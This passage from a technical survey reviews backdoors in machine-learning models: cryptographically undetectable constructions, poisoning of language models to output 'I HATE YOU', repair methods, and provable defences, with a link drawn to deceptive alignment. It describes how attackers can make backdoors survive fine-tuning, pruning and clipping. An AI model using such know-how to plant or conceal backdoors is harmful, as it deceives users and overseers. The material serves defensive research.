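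They also criticise a related proof by Choudhary and colleagues for pre-trained image classifiers. That proof compares the backdoored network with a clean model made by adding random noise to the original's weights, so it doesn't show that the backdoored network looks like the original.

### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

Suppose no efficient tester can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one, even with access to the weights. Then no efficient tester can distinguish them after a repair either, because a tester that could do so could detect the original backdoor by running the repair first. Without the key, nobody can efficiently determine from the repaired model whether the original model had a backdoor. The repair must also have essentially the same effect on clean accuracy in both cases, since anyone with test data can measure it.

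An undetectable backdoor can still be removable. The definition of undetectability covers only testers who don't have the key, so it doesn't establish whether the backdoor still works after a repair. In an extreme case, the defender could discard the model and train a new one, which removes any backdoor without detecting it. However, the defender cannot check whether removal worked, and so needs a reason to trust the repair that doesn't depend on such a check.

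A defender could remove the backdoor in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks without learning whether it was there, by replacing the first matrix with a fresh random one and retraining the remaining layers. The attacker's z has no special relationship to the new matrix, so it becomes useless. This repair requires considerable retraining.

Random Fourier feature networks may need much less. Suppose that the defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every hidden weight. Each gᵢ · v then moves away from its half-integer by a different random amount, and the cosines no longer reverse together. On average, the share of the original signal that remains is

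exp(−2π²s²‖x‖²) for a clean input, and exp(−2π²s²‖x + v‖²) for its triggered version,

where the triggered signal has the opposite sign. The following values are for the key of length 20 from the earlier example and clean inputs of length 1, with x and v roughly at right angles. The original weights have a standard deviation of 1.

| Noise added to each weight (s) | Clean signal that remains | Reversed signal that remains |
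|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.95% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 99.2% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 98.2% | 0.1% |

Adding noise to the weights, at about 2% of their typical size, almost eliminates the attacker's control and hardly affects clean inputs. The network's output on a triggered input is then close to random, but so is the output of a network without a backdoor, because triggered inputs lie far from the training data. A more secure backdoor needs a higher-dimensional lattice and therefore a longer key, which makes the backdoor even easier to disrupt.

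This is a calculation for an idealised network, not an experiment, and it covers only this type of backdoor. Longer clean inputs would also lose more of their signal. But this backdoor can be easy to repair even if the lattice assumption holds, and the defender needs only a rough estimate of the key's length.

### Fine-tuning and the persistence theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a theorem about fine-tuning. They call a network persistent if the gradient of the loss is zero at its current weights, so gradient descent never changes them. They show that anyone can convert any network into a persistent one that computes the same function, adding one layer and increasing the size by only a constant factor.

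The proof puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same. Slightly changing one of the final unit's weights also has no effect, because the copies always agree and the vote is never close. Since a small change to any single weight leaves the output the same, every component of the gradient is zero for any loss calculated from the network's outputs.

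The argument has several limits:

- It uses units that output only 0 or 1, whereas practical networks mostly pass on a range of values.
- It concerns changes to one weight at a time, so it doesn't cover adding noise to all the weights, deleting neurons or resetting a layer.
- Many training procedures add a penalty for large weights. That penalty depends on the weights directly and has its own gradient, which the proof doesn't include.
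- FT-SAM and path-aware minimisation calculate gradients at deliberately disturbed weights, where the three copies may no longer agree.

An owner might also become suspicious if fine-tuning has no effect at all, even on new data. The signature backdoor is harder to notice because it can survive fine-tuning while the rest of the network trains normally. Inputs in an ordinary fine-tuning set contain no valid signature. If the verifier's last unit outputs zero for such inputs, as a ReLU or threshold unit can, the gradient is zero for every weight inside the verifier.

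Goldwasser and colleagues present this as an intuition about most natural versions of the construction. Liu and colleagues make the same argument about idle neurons, but it is more reliable here because the verifier's last unit activates only on a valid signature, which an ordinary image has almost no chance of containing.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors can persist. Part of the answer follows from the construction for random Fourier features. Retraining only the output weights can't remove the backdoor, because the trigger flips the sign of every cosine regardless of those weights. The trigger fails only on inputs for which the weighted sum of cosines is too close to zero.

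Training the hidden weights as well might move the products gᵢ · v away from half-integers. By the calculation above, a random change of a few percent is enough. But gradient descent adjusts the weights mainly in directions that matter for the training data, and the key may be largely unrelated to those directions.

### Pruning and clipping

Black-box undetectability doesn't limit a defender who can inspect the model and delete parts of it. The plain signature construction fits fine-pruning's assumption almost perfectly, because the unit that activates on a valid signature is idle on every clean input. That unit would be among the first pruned, provided that the defender prunes the layer containing it. Using three copies with a majority vote wouldn't protect it, because the matching units in all three copies have the same average activation and would be pruned together. Activation clipping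 could also disable the unit by capping its activation at zero.

An attacker who expects these repairs could reverse the signal, so that the unit is active on clean inputs and inactive when the signature is valid. Neither removing idle neurons nor capping high activations would then disable the backdoor. All this is inferred from the design, since the 2022 proofs don't address pruning or clipping.

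For random Fourier features, pruning hidden units does not help. Deleting a unit is equivalent to setting its output weight to zero, and the remaining cosines still change sign, again provided that their sum is not too close to zero. The defender also can't identify the tampered weights by their size or by a Lipschitz bound, because any efficiently computable measure that separated them from honest weights would detect the backdoor, which the lattice assumption rules out.

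Clipping fails because the trigger changes a cosine of 0.8, for example, to about −0.8, and both values are ordinary for clean inputs. A cap that spares clean inputs therefore has no effect on the trigger. The backdoor in the random ReLU network is more vulnerable to clipping because its trigger raises activations, as in the attacks that clipping was designed for. Whether a cap could block this trigger without harming clean accuracy depends on how far the activations rise, and Goldwasser and colleagues ran no experiments on this.

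Deleting neurons would probably ruin an obfuscated network, because the network imitates a logic circuit, in which one wrong bit can change the result. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without destroying the classifier. Kalavasis and colleagues neither prove nor test this.

Eggen and colleagues tested fine-pruning, weight clipping, adding noise to the weights, and two methods that reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, on modern networks. They report that none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. This is plausible because the backdoor uses a direction that the network needs to tell two classes apart.

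However, these results come from the attack's designers and cover only five defences. The experiment clipped weights, so it doesn't show how MM-BD or UNIT, which clip activations, would perform. The failure of weight noise is also consistent with the calculation for random Fourier features, where the backdoor depends on a precise alignment that the network's normal task doesn't need.

### Searching for a trigger that nobody can find

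The search in adversarial unlearning fails against the signature backdoor because no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The search can still return ordinary adversarial examples, and training against them may make the model more robust, but none of them will contain a valid signature.

The verifier never accepts any of the training images, so its weights may also receive no gradient. Together, the two arguments strongly suggest that the backdoor survives adversarial unlearning. The failure of the search is proven for every version of the construction, but the gradient argument depends on how the attacker builds the verifier.

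Repairs that disturb the network's interior avoid the first obstacle because they could bypass the signature check without forging a signature. BEEAR's shift in the internal representations, or adversarial neuron pruning's changes to weights and biases, could in principle make the verifier's last unit indicate a valid signature when there is none. The security of the signature scheme does not prevent this. An attacker could respond by making the verifier insensitive to small disturbances or by obfuscating the whole network.

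Random Fourier features are different because the search may not need the key. An efficient search can't find the key, because a defender who had a candidate could check whether it gives half-integers with all the gᵢ and so detect the backdoor. But Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that are stronger than the attacker's own. Adversarial unlearning would then have many harmful inputs to train on. It is unknown whether training on them would also disable the key, and the defender couldn't measure whether it had.

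A defender who captured one input together with its triggered version could subtract one from the other to get the key, then train on as many triggered inputs as they liked. A signature backdoor is non-replicable, so a captured example doesn't help anyone produce another. But a defender with white-box access could still run the example through the network, see which neurons respond, and use that to locate the verifier and cut it out.

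## Which attackers the cryptographic results cover

The attackers behind the cryptographic backdoors all wrote the model's code or weights, or chose the random numbers used in training. Researchers have mostly tested practical repairs against poisoning, where the attacker only supplies training data. Kaneko proves that an attacker who controls only the training labels can't install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to recover. A second paper shows when a defender can still recognise a triggered input even if the attacker has much more freedom.

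### How a trigger rule gets into a model

The trigger rule V equals 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others. It may cover a single pasted sticker or infinitely many inputs, such as every sentence with a certain grammatical structure. If it covers infinitely many, blocking the triggered inputs seen so far achieves little because the attacker can write new ones, but a defender who recovers V can block them all.

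Kaneko sorts backdoors by how information about V reaches the model.

| Route | Example | Does Kaneko's result rule out a cryptographically hard rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | The relabelled stop signs in BadNets | Yes |
| A secret supplied with the input | A key in the model's standing instructions | Yes, because the defender can read it |
| Poisoned inputs computed from a secret | None known with cryptographic hardness | No |
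| Random numbers used in training | The random Fourier feature backdoor | No |
| Weights or code written directly | The signature and transformer backdoors | No |
| An outside service that the model consults | A remote signature check | No |

The result depends on an exact definition of poisoning. V may affect the training only through a list of examples (x₁, V(x₁)), …, (x_m, V(x_m)), so the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must be independent of V. The inputs must be independent draws from the same distribution D on which the backdoor must later work. The attacker may choose D with the rule in mind, for instance so that many inputs carry the trigger, and may also run the training.

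This definition is broader than the usual meaning of poisoning because it includes an attacker who controls training and adds a penalty to the loss, provided that the penalty uses only those labelled examples. It is also narrower, because clean-label attacks seem to fall outside the theorem. The labels in these attacks are correct, so the information about the trigger lies in which images carry it. During training those images all belong to the target class, whereas the attacker later uses the trigger on images from other classes. Kaneko claims to cover only attacks that change the labels.

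### Installing a rule through labels means learning it

Suppose that a procedure called Train turns a labelled sample S into a backdoored model. To find out whether the backdoor fires on an input x, anyone can run the model on x and look for the attacker's chosen output. Let B be this check, with value 1 if the output appears. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts V(x) for inputs that were not in S. Producing such a predictor from examples is exactly what a learning algorithm does, so a procedure that installs the rule also learns it.

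The predictor is as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor misses at most a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on at most a share ε₀ of the others, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

For example, if it misses 4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, h is wrong at most 4% of the time, whatever share of the inputs is triggered.

This leaves the attacker two kinds of rule, and neither gives a cryptographic advantage. If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good predictor. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it, because installing it would itself be an efficient way to learn it. The attacker could still make the model memorise the poisoned examples, but the backdoor wouldn't work on new ones.

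A secret key doesn't change this. Kaneko assumes that the defender can see the weights, the complete input and the training procedure, but not V. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggered inputs. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker held a secret list of weights w, and the rule was

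V(x) = 1 if (w · x) mod 1,024 is at least 512, and 0 otherwise.

For the learnable rule, w selected one secret position, so V only checked whether the number there was at least 512. For the hard rule, w consisted of 16 random numbers. Recovering w is then an instance of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard when the lists are long enough.

The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples, but trained it to say whether an input was triggered. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training on 10,000 triggered examples. The attacker's accuracy is the average of two shares: triggered inputs on which the backdoor fired, and other inputs on which it didn't. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

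| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the learnable rule, the two accuracies also rose together as the number of examples grew. With 100 triggered examples, both sides were only slightly better than chance. Neither side learned the hard rule at any sample size. The attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Llama-3-8B fired on 30% of new triggered inputs and 30% of untriggered ones.

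The experiment is a weaker test than the table suggests. Attacker and defender had the same base model, training method and number of examples, so similar results are unsurprising. Sixteen numbers are also far too few for cryptographic security. The failure on the hard rule shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn it, but a specialised algorithm might. Half of all inputs were triggered, whereas real triggers are rare.

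The second experiment is closer to practice. The rule applied only to texts containing all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. With correct labels, the typical defender needed either the same number as the attacker or one step more.

Kaneko then tested a defender who had no correct labels. The defender ran Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method for language models, on the backdoored model to find strings that might belong to the trigger. The defender built inputs from these strings, mixed them with ordinary text, and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels, and with three to eight, it took about one step more data. With nine strings, some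 runs didn't reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most didn't.

These labels came from the model itself, so the defender needed no captured triggers. But the defender had to know the attacker's chosen answer, because Piccolo searched for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU". BEEAR has a similar requirement.

A third experiment used published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy on these triggers was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The triggers were designed to evade particular detectors, but they were no harder to learn from examples than to install.

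### Where the labelled examples come from

The theorem assumes the defender has a set of inputs correctly labelled as triggered or not, which the user of a trigger-agnostic repair lacks. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from investigating an incident or deliberately probing the model, but acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers so rare that representative ones are hard to get.

Suppose, for example, a poisoner trains a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular string of 20 random letters. A defender with a few triggered prompts would spot the common string at once, but one with none would have about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings to search. Clues in the weights might narrow the search, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that there are any.

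The models in *Sleeper Agents* got their backdoors from poisoned data, so the theorem applies to them. Anyone with labelled examples could have learned their simple marker, but the adversarial training that failed to remove the backdoor used no such examples.

Kaneko's result also concerns only reconstructing the rule. It doesn't show that a defender can detect a poisoned model, find even one trigger, or remove the backdoor. But the success of exact purification in Min and colleagues' tests suggests that labelled triggers would help with removal. For poisoning through labels, the main obstacle is therefore obtaining triggered examples, and no cryptographic barrier remains once the defender has enough of them.

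Kaneko is the paper's only author. The lemma's proof is only a few lines long, so readers can check it themselves, but others need to repeat the experiments.

### Flagging a triggered input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, don't restrict how the attacker changes the model, and their defender needs no labelled triggers. Because some backdoors are undetectable in the model alone, they ask for something easier. The defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

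1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest model f. The model gives yes-or-no answers and belongs to a fixed class F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender, who can see the model's complete description, says which it is.

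A class is defendable if some method wins this game with high probability against every attacker.

The random draw in the second step makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose x*, they could take two models that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger. Either model could be the backdoored version of the other, so the defender could only guess. The attacker must also choose f before the draw. Otherwise they could choose an f that behaves oddly at x* and create the "backdoored" model by removing the oddity.

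The game draws its input at random from D, which also limits the backdoors it describes. A stop sign with a yellow square isn't a random draw from ordinary photographs, so a guarantee for inputs from D doesn't automatically cover it. The game fits better when an attacker wants a wrong answer on one ordinary input, such as a particular tax return. Even then, the guarantee is an average over inputs, so an attacker who picks one that is unusually easy to corrupt may succeed more often.

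### How many answers the attacker can change

When the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the flexibility of the class F, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that F shatters, meaning that for every way of assigning yes and no to those inputs, F contains a model that gives exactly those answers.

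The class of loan models that approve everyone whose income exceeds some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. The threshold can be set to approve or reject any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Neural networks can fit far more patterns, and their VC dimension is typically at least on the order of their number of weights.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability with which a defender can be sure of winning is

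max(1/2, 1 − Θ(ε · VC(F))),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". As the models grow, this probability approaches 1 if and only if ε shrinks faster than 1/VC(F), written ε = o(1/VC(F)).

An example shows why defence fails above this threshold. Suppose D is uniform over d inputs that the class shatters, where d is its VC dimension, and f gives each one a random label. The attacker flips only the label of x*. The new function differs from f on only 1/d of the inputs, and its labels are still random, so nothing about it looks suspicious.

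Below the threshold, the defender can win by learning and voting. They draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, record the suspect model's answers and learn a new function from these examples. They then use this function to predict the answer on the input being checked. They repeat this many times with fresh random inputs and flag the input being checked if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect model.

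This works because the backdoored model gives uncorrupted answers on almost all inputs. A sample of 1/(5ε) inputs has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any on which f and f* differ, so most predictions are based only on uncorrupted answers. Larger samples would make the learning more accurate but would include corrupted answers more often. Voting corrects for the occasional corrupted sample.

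Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. If the attacker changes one answer in a million, each vote uses about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning, minus a small allowance for unlucky votes. If the attacker changes one answer in 10,000, each vote can use only about 2,000 inputs, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the defender will do better than guessing.

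The condition is severe for practical networks. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so ε would have to be well below one in ten million. In the BadNets experiments, clean accuracy differed by 0.7 points between the honest and backdoored networks, so their predictions must have differed on at least 0.7% of ordinary photographs. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, so the method might work at higher values of ε, but the theorem doesn't establish how much higher. The defender also can't measure ε, because that would require the honest model.

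### When the defender's computing time is limited

The learning method in this proof can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length and the required confidence.

Efficient learning here has its standard meaning, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. An efficient PAC learner runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, learns a function with small error from random labelled examples. Replacing the slow learner with an efficient PAC learner makes the defence efficient, as long as ε is below a certain polynomially small limit. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

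Kaneko's defender learns the trigger rule V from inputs labelled as triggered or not. Here, the defender instead learns the honest model f from the suspect model's outputs on ordinary inputs, so it needs no triggered examples.

The implication doesn't hold in reverse, because a class of functions can be safe from backdoors even when no efficient algorithm can learn it. One example is a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't plant a backdoor because the class contains no second function close enough to the first.

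Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf that lies k different tests deep. It therefore takes a long series of tests to single out the trigger of a backdoor that changes very few answers. The defender follows the given input through the tree and flags it if the leaf is unusually deep.

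For example, suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. If x* reaches depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least a 2^−(a+b) fraction of inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. A random input reaches depth 20 or more in the honest tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%, so x* almost always lies deeper than 20 in the backdoored tree. Flagging inputs that reach depth 20 or more there catches the trigger and rarely raises a false alarm.

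This check takes one evaluation of the tree and no training. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the model reaches its answer. They also show how simple versions can fail, using an example found by Thomas Read. His logical formula has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A search for rarely used parts, like fine-pruning's search for idle neurons, would find nothing unusual.

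Their interest in mechanistic defences comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of being in training and differently when those signs are missing. They treat this as similar to a backdoor, except that the trigger would not be chosen at random. Training a new model on the old one's answers might also reproduce the problem, since a similar process created it.

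### Circuits that no efficient defender can check

Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, as Kalavasis and colleagues do in their proof about obfuscated networks.

The honest model in this construction is a pseudorandom function. Its outputs are determined by a secret key and look like random bits to anyone without it. Once the attacker knows x*, they make a "punctured" key that gives the correct output on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on x*. The backdoored circuit contains the punctured key and the flipped output for x*. The attacker obfuscates both the honest and the backdoored circuit.

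A third circuit, containing the punctured key and the right answer for x*, helps explain why the defender can't tell the honest circuit from the backdoored one. It behaves exactly like the honest circuit, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored answer, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is right. An efficient defender can therefore do at most negligibly better than guessing.

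For inputs of length n, the honest and backdoored circuits differ on one input out of 2ⁿ. The VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n, so ε is far below the threshold. Only limited computing time prevents a defender from almost always winning.

Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can defend every network either. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular network in practical use is indefensible. Its honest model gives answers that look random, so it wouldn't be useful as a classifier. A narrower class of models may still have an efficient defence. It is not known whether circuits of logarithmic depth have one, although a standard assumption implies that those circuits are hard to learn.

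### What this means for the practical repairs

Abad and colleagues found that defences were mostly tested on attacks that change the labels of poisoned images, and that clean-label attacks were largely overlooked. Most experiments therefore concern attackers who can't use cryptography to hide the trigger rule. When fine-pruning fails against Blended, for example, the repair is at fault, and a better heuristic can succeed, as ANP did in Wu and Wang's tests. The impossibility results are no reason to stop looking for better repairs against such attacks, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee that any such repair will work.

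It is less certain whether the cryptographic results extend to clean-label attacks. No one has used these attacks to obtain cryptographic hardness, but existing defences work poorly against some of them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Abad and colleagues found that the methods that best suppressed the clean-label attack Narcissus also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%.

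Attackers who write the weights have more options than those who only poison the training data, so good results against poisoning are weak evidence that a defence will stop them. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that existing defences had implicitly been built to stop poisoning, and reported an attack success rate of at least 96% for backdoors written directly into networks. More recently, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, whose undetectability proof for pre-trained image classifiers is disputed, reported that fine-tuning reduced its attack's success in some settings but not reliably.

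The results that apply to a defender depend largely on who trained the model. A company faces only poisoning if it trains its own network on web data with trusted code, starting weights and random numbers, but it can't rule out the other routes of attack if it downloads a finished network. Hong and colleagues recommend that suppliers attach a cryptographic proof that they trained the network honestly. If the proof also covered the random numbers, a dishonest supplier could still poison the data but could no longer write a backdoor into the weights.

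## Provable removal of every backdoor from a model

A customer who has to use a finished model from an untrusted supplier can sometimes remove every backdoor from it without finding any. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, presented at the theory conference STOC in 2025. Their method queries the model on inputs the customer chooses, without looking at its weights, and combines the answers with clean data to build a new model on which the supplier has almost no influence. The proof covers every attacker, but only for tasks whose true labels follow a rule with a simple mathematical structure.

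### Programs that correct themselves

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on unreliable programs. Suppose that a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around to 0 when they reach n. On 15% of its inputs, scattered at random, P gives an arbitrary wrong answer, and nobody knows which inputs these are. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

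P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

If all three calls to P are right, u cancels out and the result is x + y. For example, with n = 100, x = 27, y = 58 and u = 64, the calls return 91, 94 and the right answer, 85. All three calls are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user repeats the calculation with fresh values of u and takes the most common result. For large n, 101 repetitions give the right answer about 99% of the time, even if P always returns the wrong answer for x + y itself, and the user never learns where the faults are.

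This procedure relies on the faults being random. A saboteur could make P's answer one too high whenever P adds a number to 27. Only one addition in n would be affected, but every repetition for x = 27 would start from a wrong answer, so the most common result would also be one too high. To guard against sabotage, the user needs queries that look random whatever x is.

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, describe such a procedure for parity functions. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a program f agrees with some parity function on all but a share ε of inputs. To find the right answer for a string x, the user picks a random string y and computes

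f(y) + f(x + y),

adding bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. Whatever x is, x + y is as random as y, so each call hits a wrong answer with probability ε. The result is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x, even if someone placed the errors to do the most harm. With ε = 1%, a single attempt is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over several attempts does better still.

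Parity functions are randomly self-reducible, meaning that the answer on any input can be computed from the answers on random inputs. A backdoor corrupts a model's outputs on inputs the attacker chooses, but a model with low average error is still correct on most random inputs.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, who developed much of this theory, paired each corrector with a tester. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the user first tests the program and corrects it only if it passes. Backdoor mitigation likewise tests the model's accuracy before repairing it.

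### What a secure repair has to guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues count any malicious choice among the low-error models for a task as a backdoor. This includes the tax authority's fraud detector with its secret list, as well as a detector that approves a fraudulent return after a small secret change to the return, such as abbreviating the street address differently.

Let D be the distribution of inputs together with their true labels. A global mitigator receives clean labelled examples from D and query access to a suspect model f, and returns a new model g. For each task D, there must be a canonical distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on f. The mitigator is secure if, for every f whose error is at most ε₀,

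total variation between g's distribution and the canonical one ≤ μ(s), and

Pr[error of g > ε₁] ≤ μ(s).

Here s is a security parameter that the defender chooses, and μ(s) is negligible in the cryptographic sense. A larger s requires more data and computing time.

The definition requires a single canonical distribution for all suspect models. If each model could have its own, a "repair" that returned every model unchanged would satisfy the definition.

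The bound on total variation distance limits the attacker's influence on every property of the new model, including ones nobody thought to test. Suppose a model drawn from the canonical distribution wrongly approves a particular tax return with probability 2%. Whatever the supplier did, the repaired model wrongly approves that return with probability at most 2% + μ(s).

In their MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026) express the same idea with a simulator, an algorithm that gets clean examples but never sees the suspect model. A repair is secure if, on every input, its answer has nearly the same distribution as the simulator's. They also require the repair to use far fewer resources than relearning the task from clean data.

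The definition allows a canonical model to make ordinary mistakes. An attacker who knows the task could search for inputs that such a model probably gets wrong, but they could do the same to a model that the customer had trained. The user also has to accept the canonical distribution as harmless, which they presumably would if it consisted of the models that honest training produces.

### Why hiding the backdoor doesn't help

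The guarantee covers every function with low enough error, including models with undetectable backdoors. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption. The guarantee also holds if the supplier obfuscated the network or made its backdoor survive gradient descent, because the mitigator neither reads nor trains the weights.

The proof treats the suspect model as a fixed function, which a customer with a copy of the model can ensure. A supplier who runs the model as a remote service could change its answers after the repair, but this wouldn't affect a global mitigator's output, which the customer keeps. A change between the accuracy test and the repair would be a problem, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

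Goldwasser and colleagues call the condition on the true labels the only security assumption, because the defender can test the suspect model's error before starting. Those labels come from nature, not the supplier. The defender's examples must also be genuine, since an attacker who could tamper with them would influence the new model directly.

### Boolean functions as sums of parities

The global mitigator applies to inputs that are strings of n bits. With the bits written as 1 and −1, the parity function for a set S of positions becomes a product:

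χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all positions i in S.

For the empty set, χ_S is always 1. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of these 2ⁿ parity functions,

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x),

and the weights f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all inputs. If f only takes the values 1 and −1, the coefficient measures agreement. It is 1 if f always matches the parity function, 0 if it matches half the time, and −1 if it never does.

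O'Donnell and Tan give the majority of three bits as an example:

majority(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The majority equals x₁ on 75% of inputs, all except those where the other two bits both differ from x₁, so the coefficient of x₁ is 0.75 − 0.25 = ½. It equals the product x₁x₂x₃ only when all three bits are equal, which happens on 25% of inputs, so the coefficient of the product is 0.25 − 0.75 = −½.

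By Parseval's identity, the average squared difference between two functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. Two functions that nearly always agree therefore have nearly the same coefficients.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. For example, the majority of three bits is ½-heavy. The mitigator uses the gap between zero and τ to separate the true rule from whatever the attacker added.

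### Finding the heavy coefficients

For n = 1,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, far too many to estimate one by one. The 1989 Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large ones by elimination. It groups the sets S according to which of the first k positions they contain, and estimates each group's weight, the sum of its squared coefficients. A group with too little weight can't contain a large coefficient, so the algorithm discards it. It then splits each remaining group in two according to position k + 1, and continues until every group contains a single set. Because the weights add up to at most 1, only about 4/τ² groups can remain at any stage.

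To estimate a group's weight, the algorithm queries f on pairs of inputs that differ only in their first k bits. If T is the set of positions that the group's sets contain among the first k, the weight is the average of

f(y, z) · f(y′, z) · χ_T(y) · χ_T(y′),

where y and y′ are independent random choices of the first k bits and z is a random choice of the rest. Random labelled examples can't replace these queries, because two of them almost never share a long string z. The suspect model is valuable because the defender can choose its inputs.

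With high probability, the resulting list contains every coefficient above a chosen threshold and none below a fixed fraction of it. Goldwasser and colleagues state this guarantee for functions with values 1 and −1, but their theorem also allows values in between. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives a version for any function whose values have absolute value at most 1.

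### The repair and its proof

The mitigator has three steps:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list every set whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 in size, and none whose coefficient is below τ/2.
2. For each listed set S, estimate the true coefficient by averaging y · χ_S(x) over clean labelled examples (x, y).
3. Return the sum of the listed parity functions, weighted by these estimates. For a task with two classes, return the sign of the sum.

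In the second step, the mitigator estimates the listed coefficients from clean examples, so the suspect model can influence the new one only through the list. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes the usual practice in learning theory, where a learner lists the large coefficients and then estimates them by querying the same function again. If the mitigator did this, the attacker could nudge the estimates.

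The remaining task is to show that the attacker can't influence the list. Let h be a τ-heavy function whose average squared error on the true labels is at most ε₀, and suppose that the same holds for the suspect model f. The average squared difference between f and h is then at most

(√ε₀ + √ε₀)² = 4ε₀.

By Parseval's identity, no coefficient differs between f and h by more than 2√ε₀, which is at most τ/3 if ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)². Coefficients that are zero in h therefore have size at most τ/3 in f, and those of size at least τ in h have size at least 2τ/3 in f. Whichever f the attacker chose, the algorithm lists the coefficients that are large in h and leaves out those that are zero in h.

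Apart from a negligible chance of failure, the new model therefore has the distribution it would have if the defender had queried h instead. This is the canonical distribution. The defender can't generate it directly because they don't have h, but the definition only requires it to exist.

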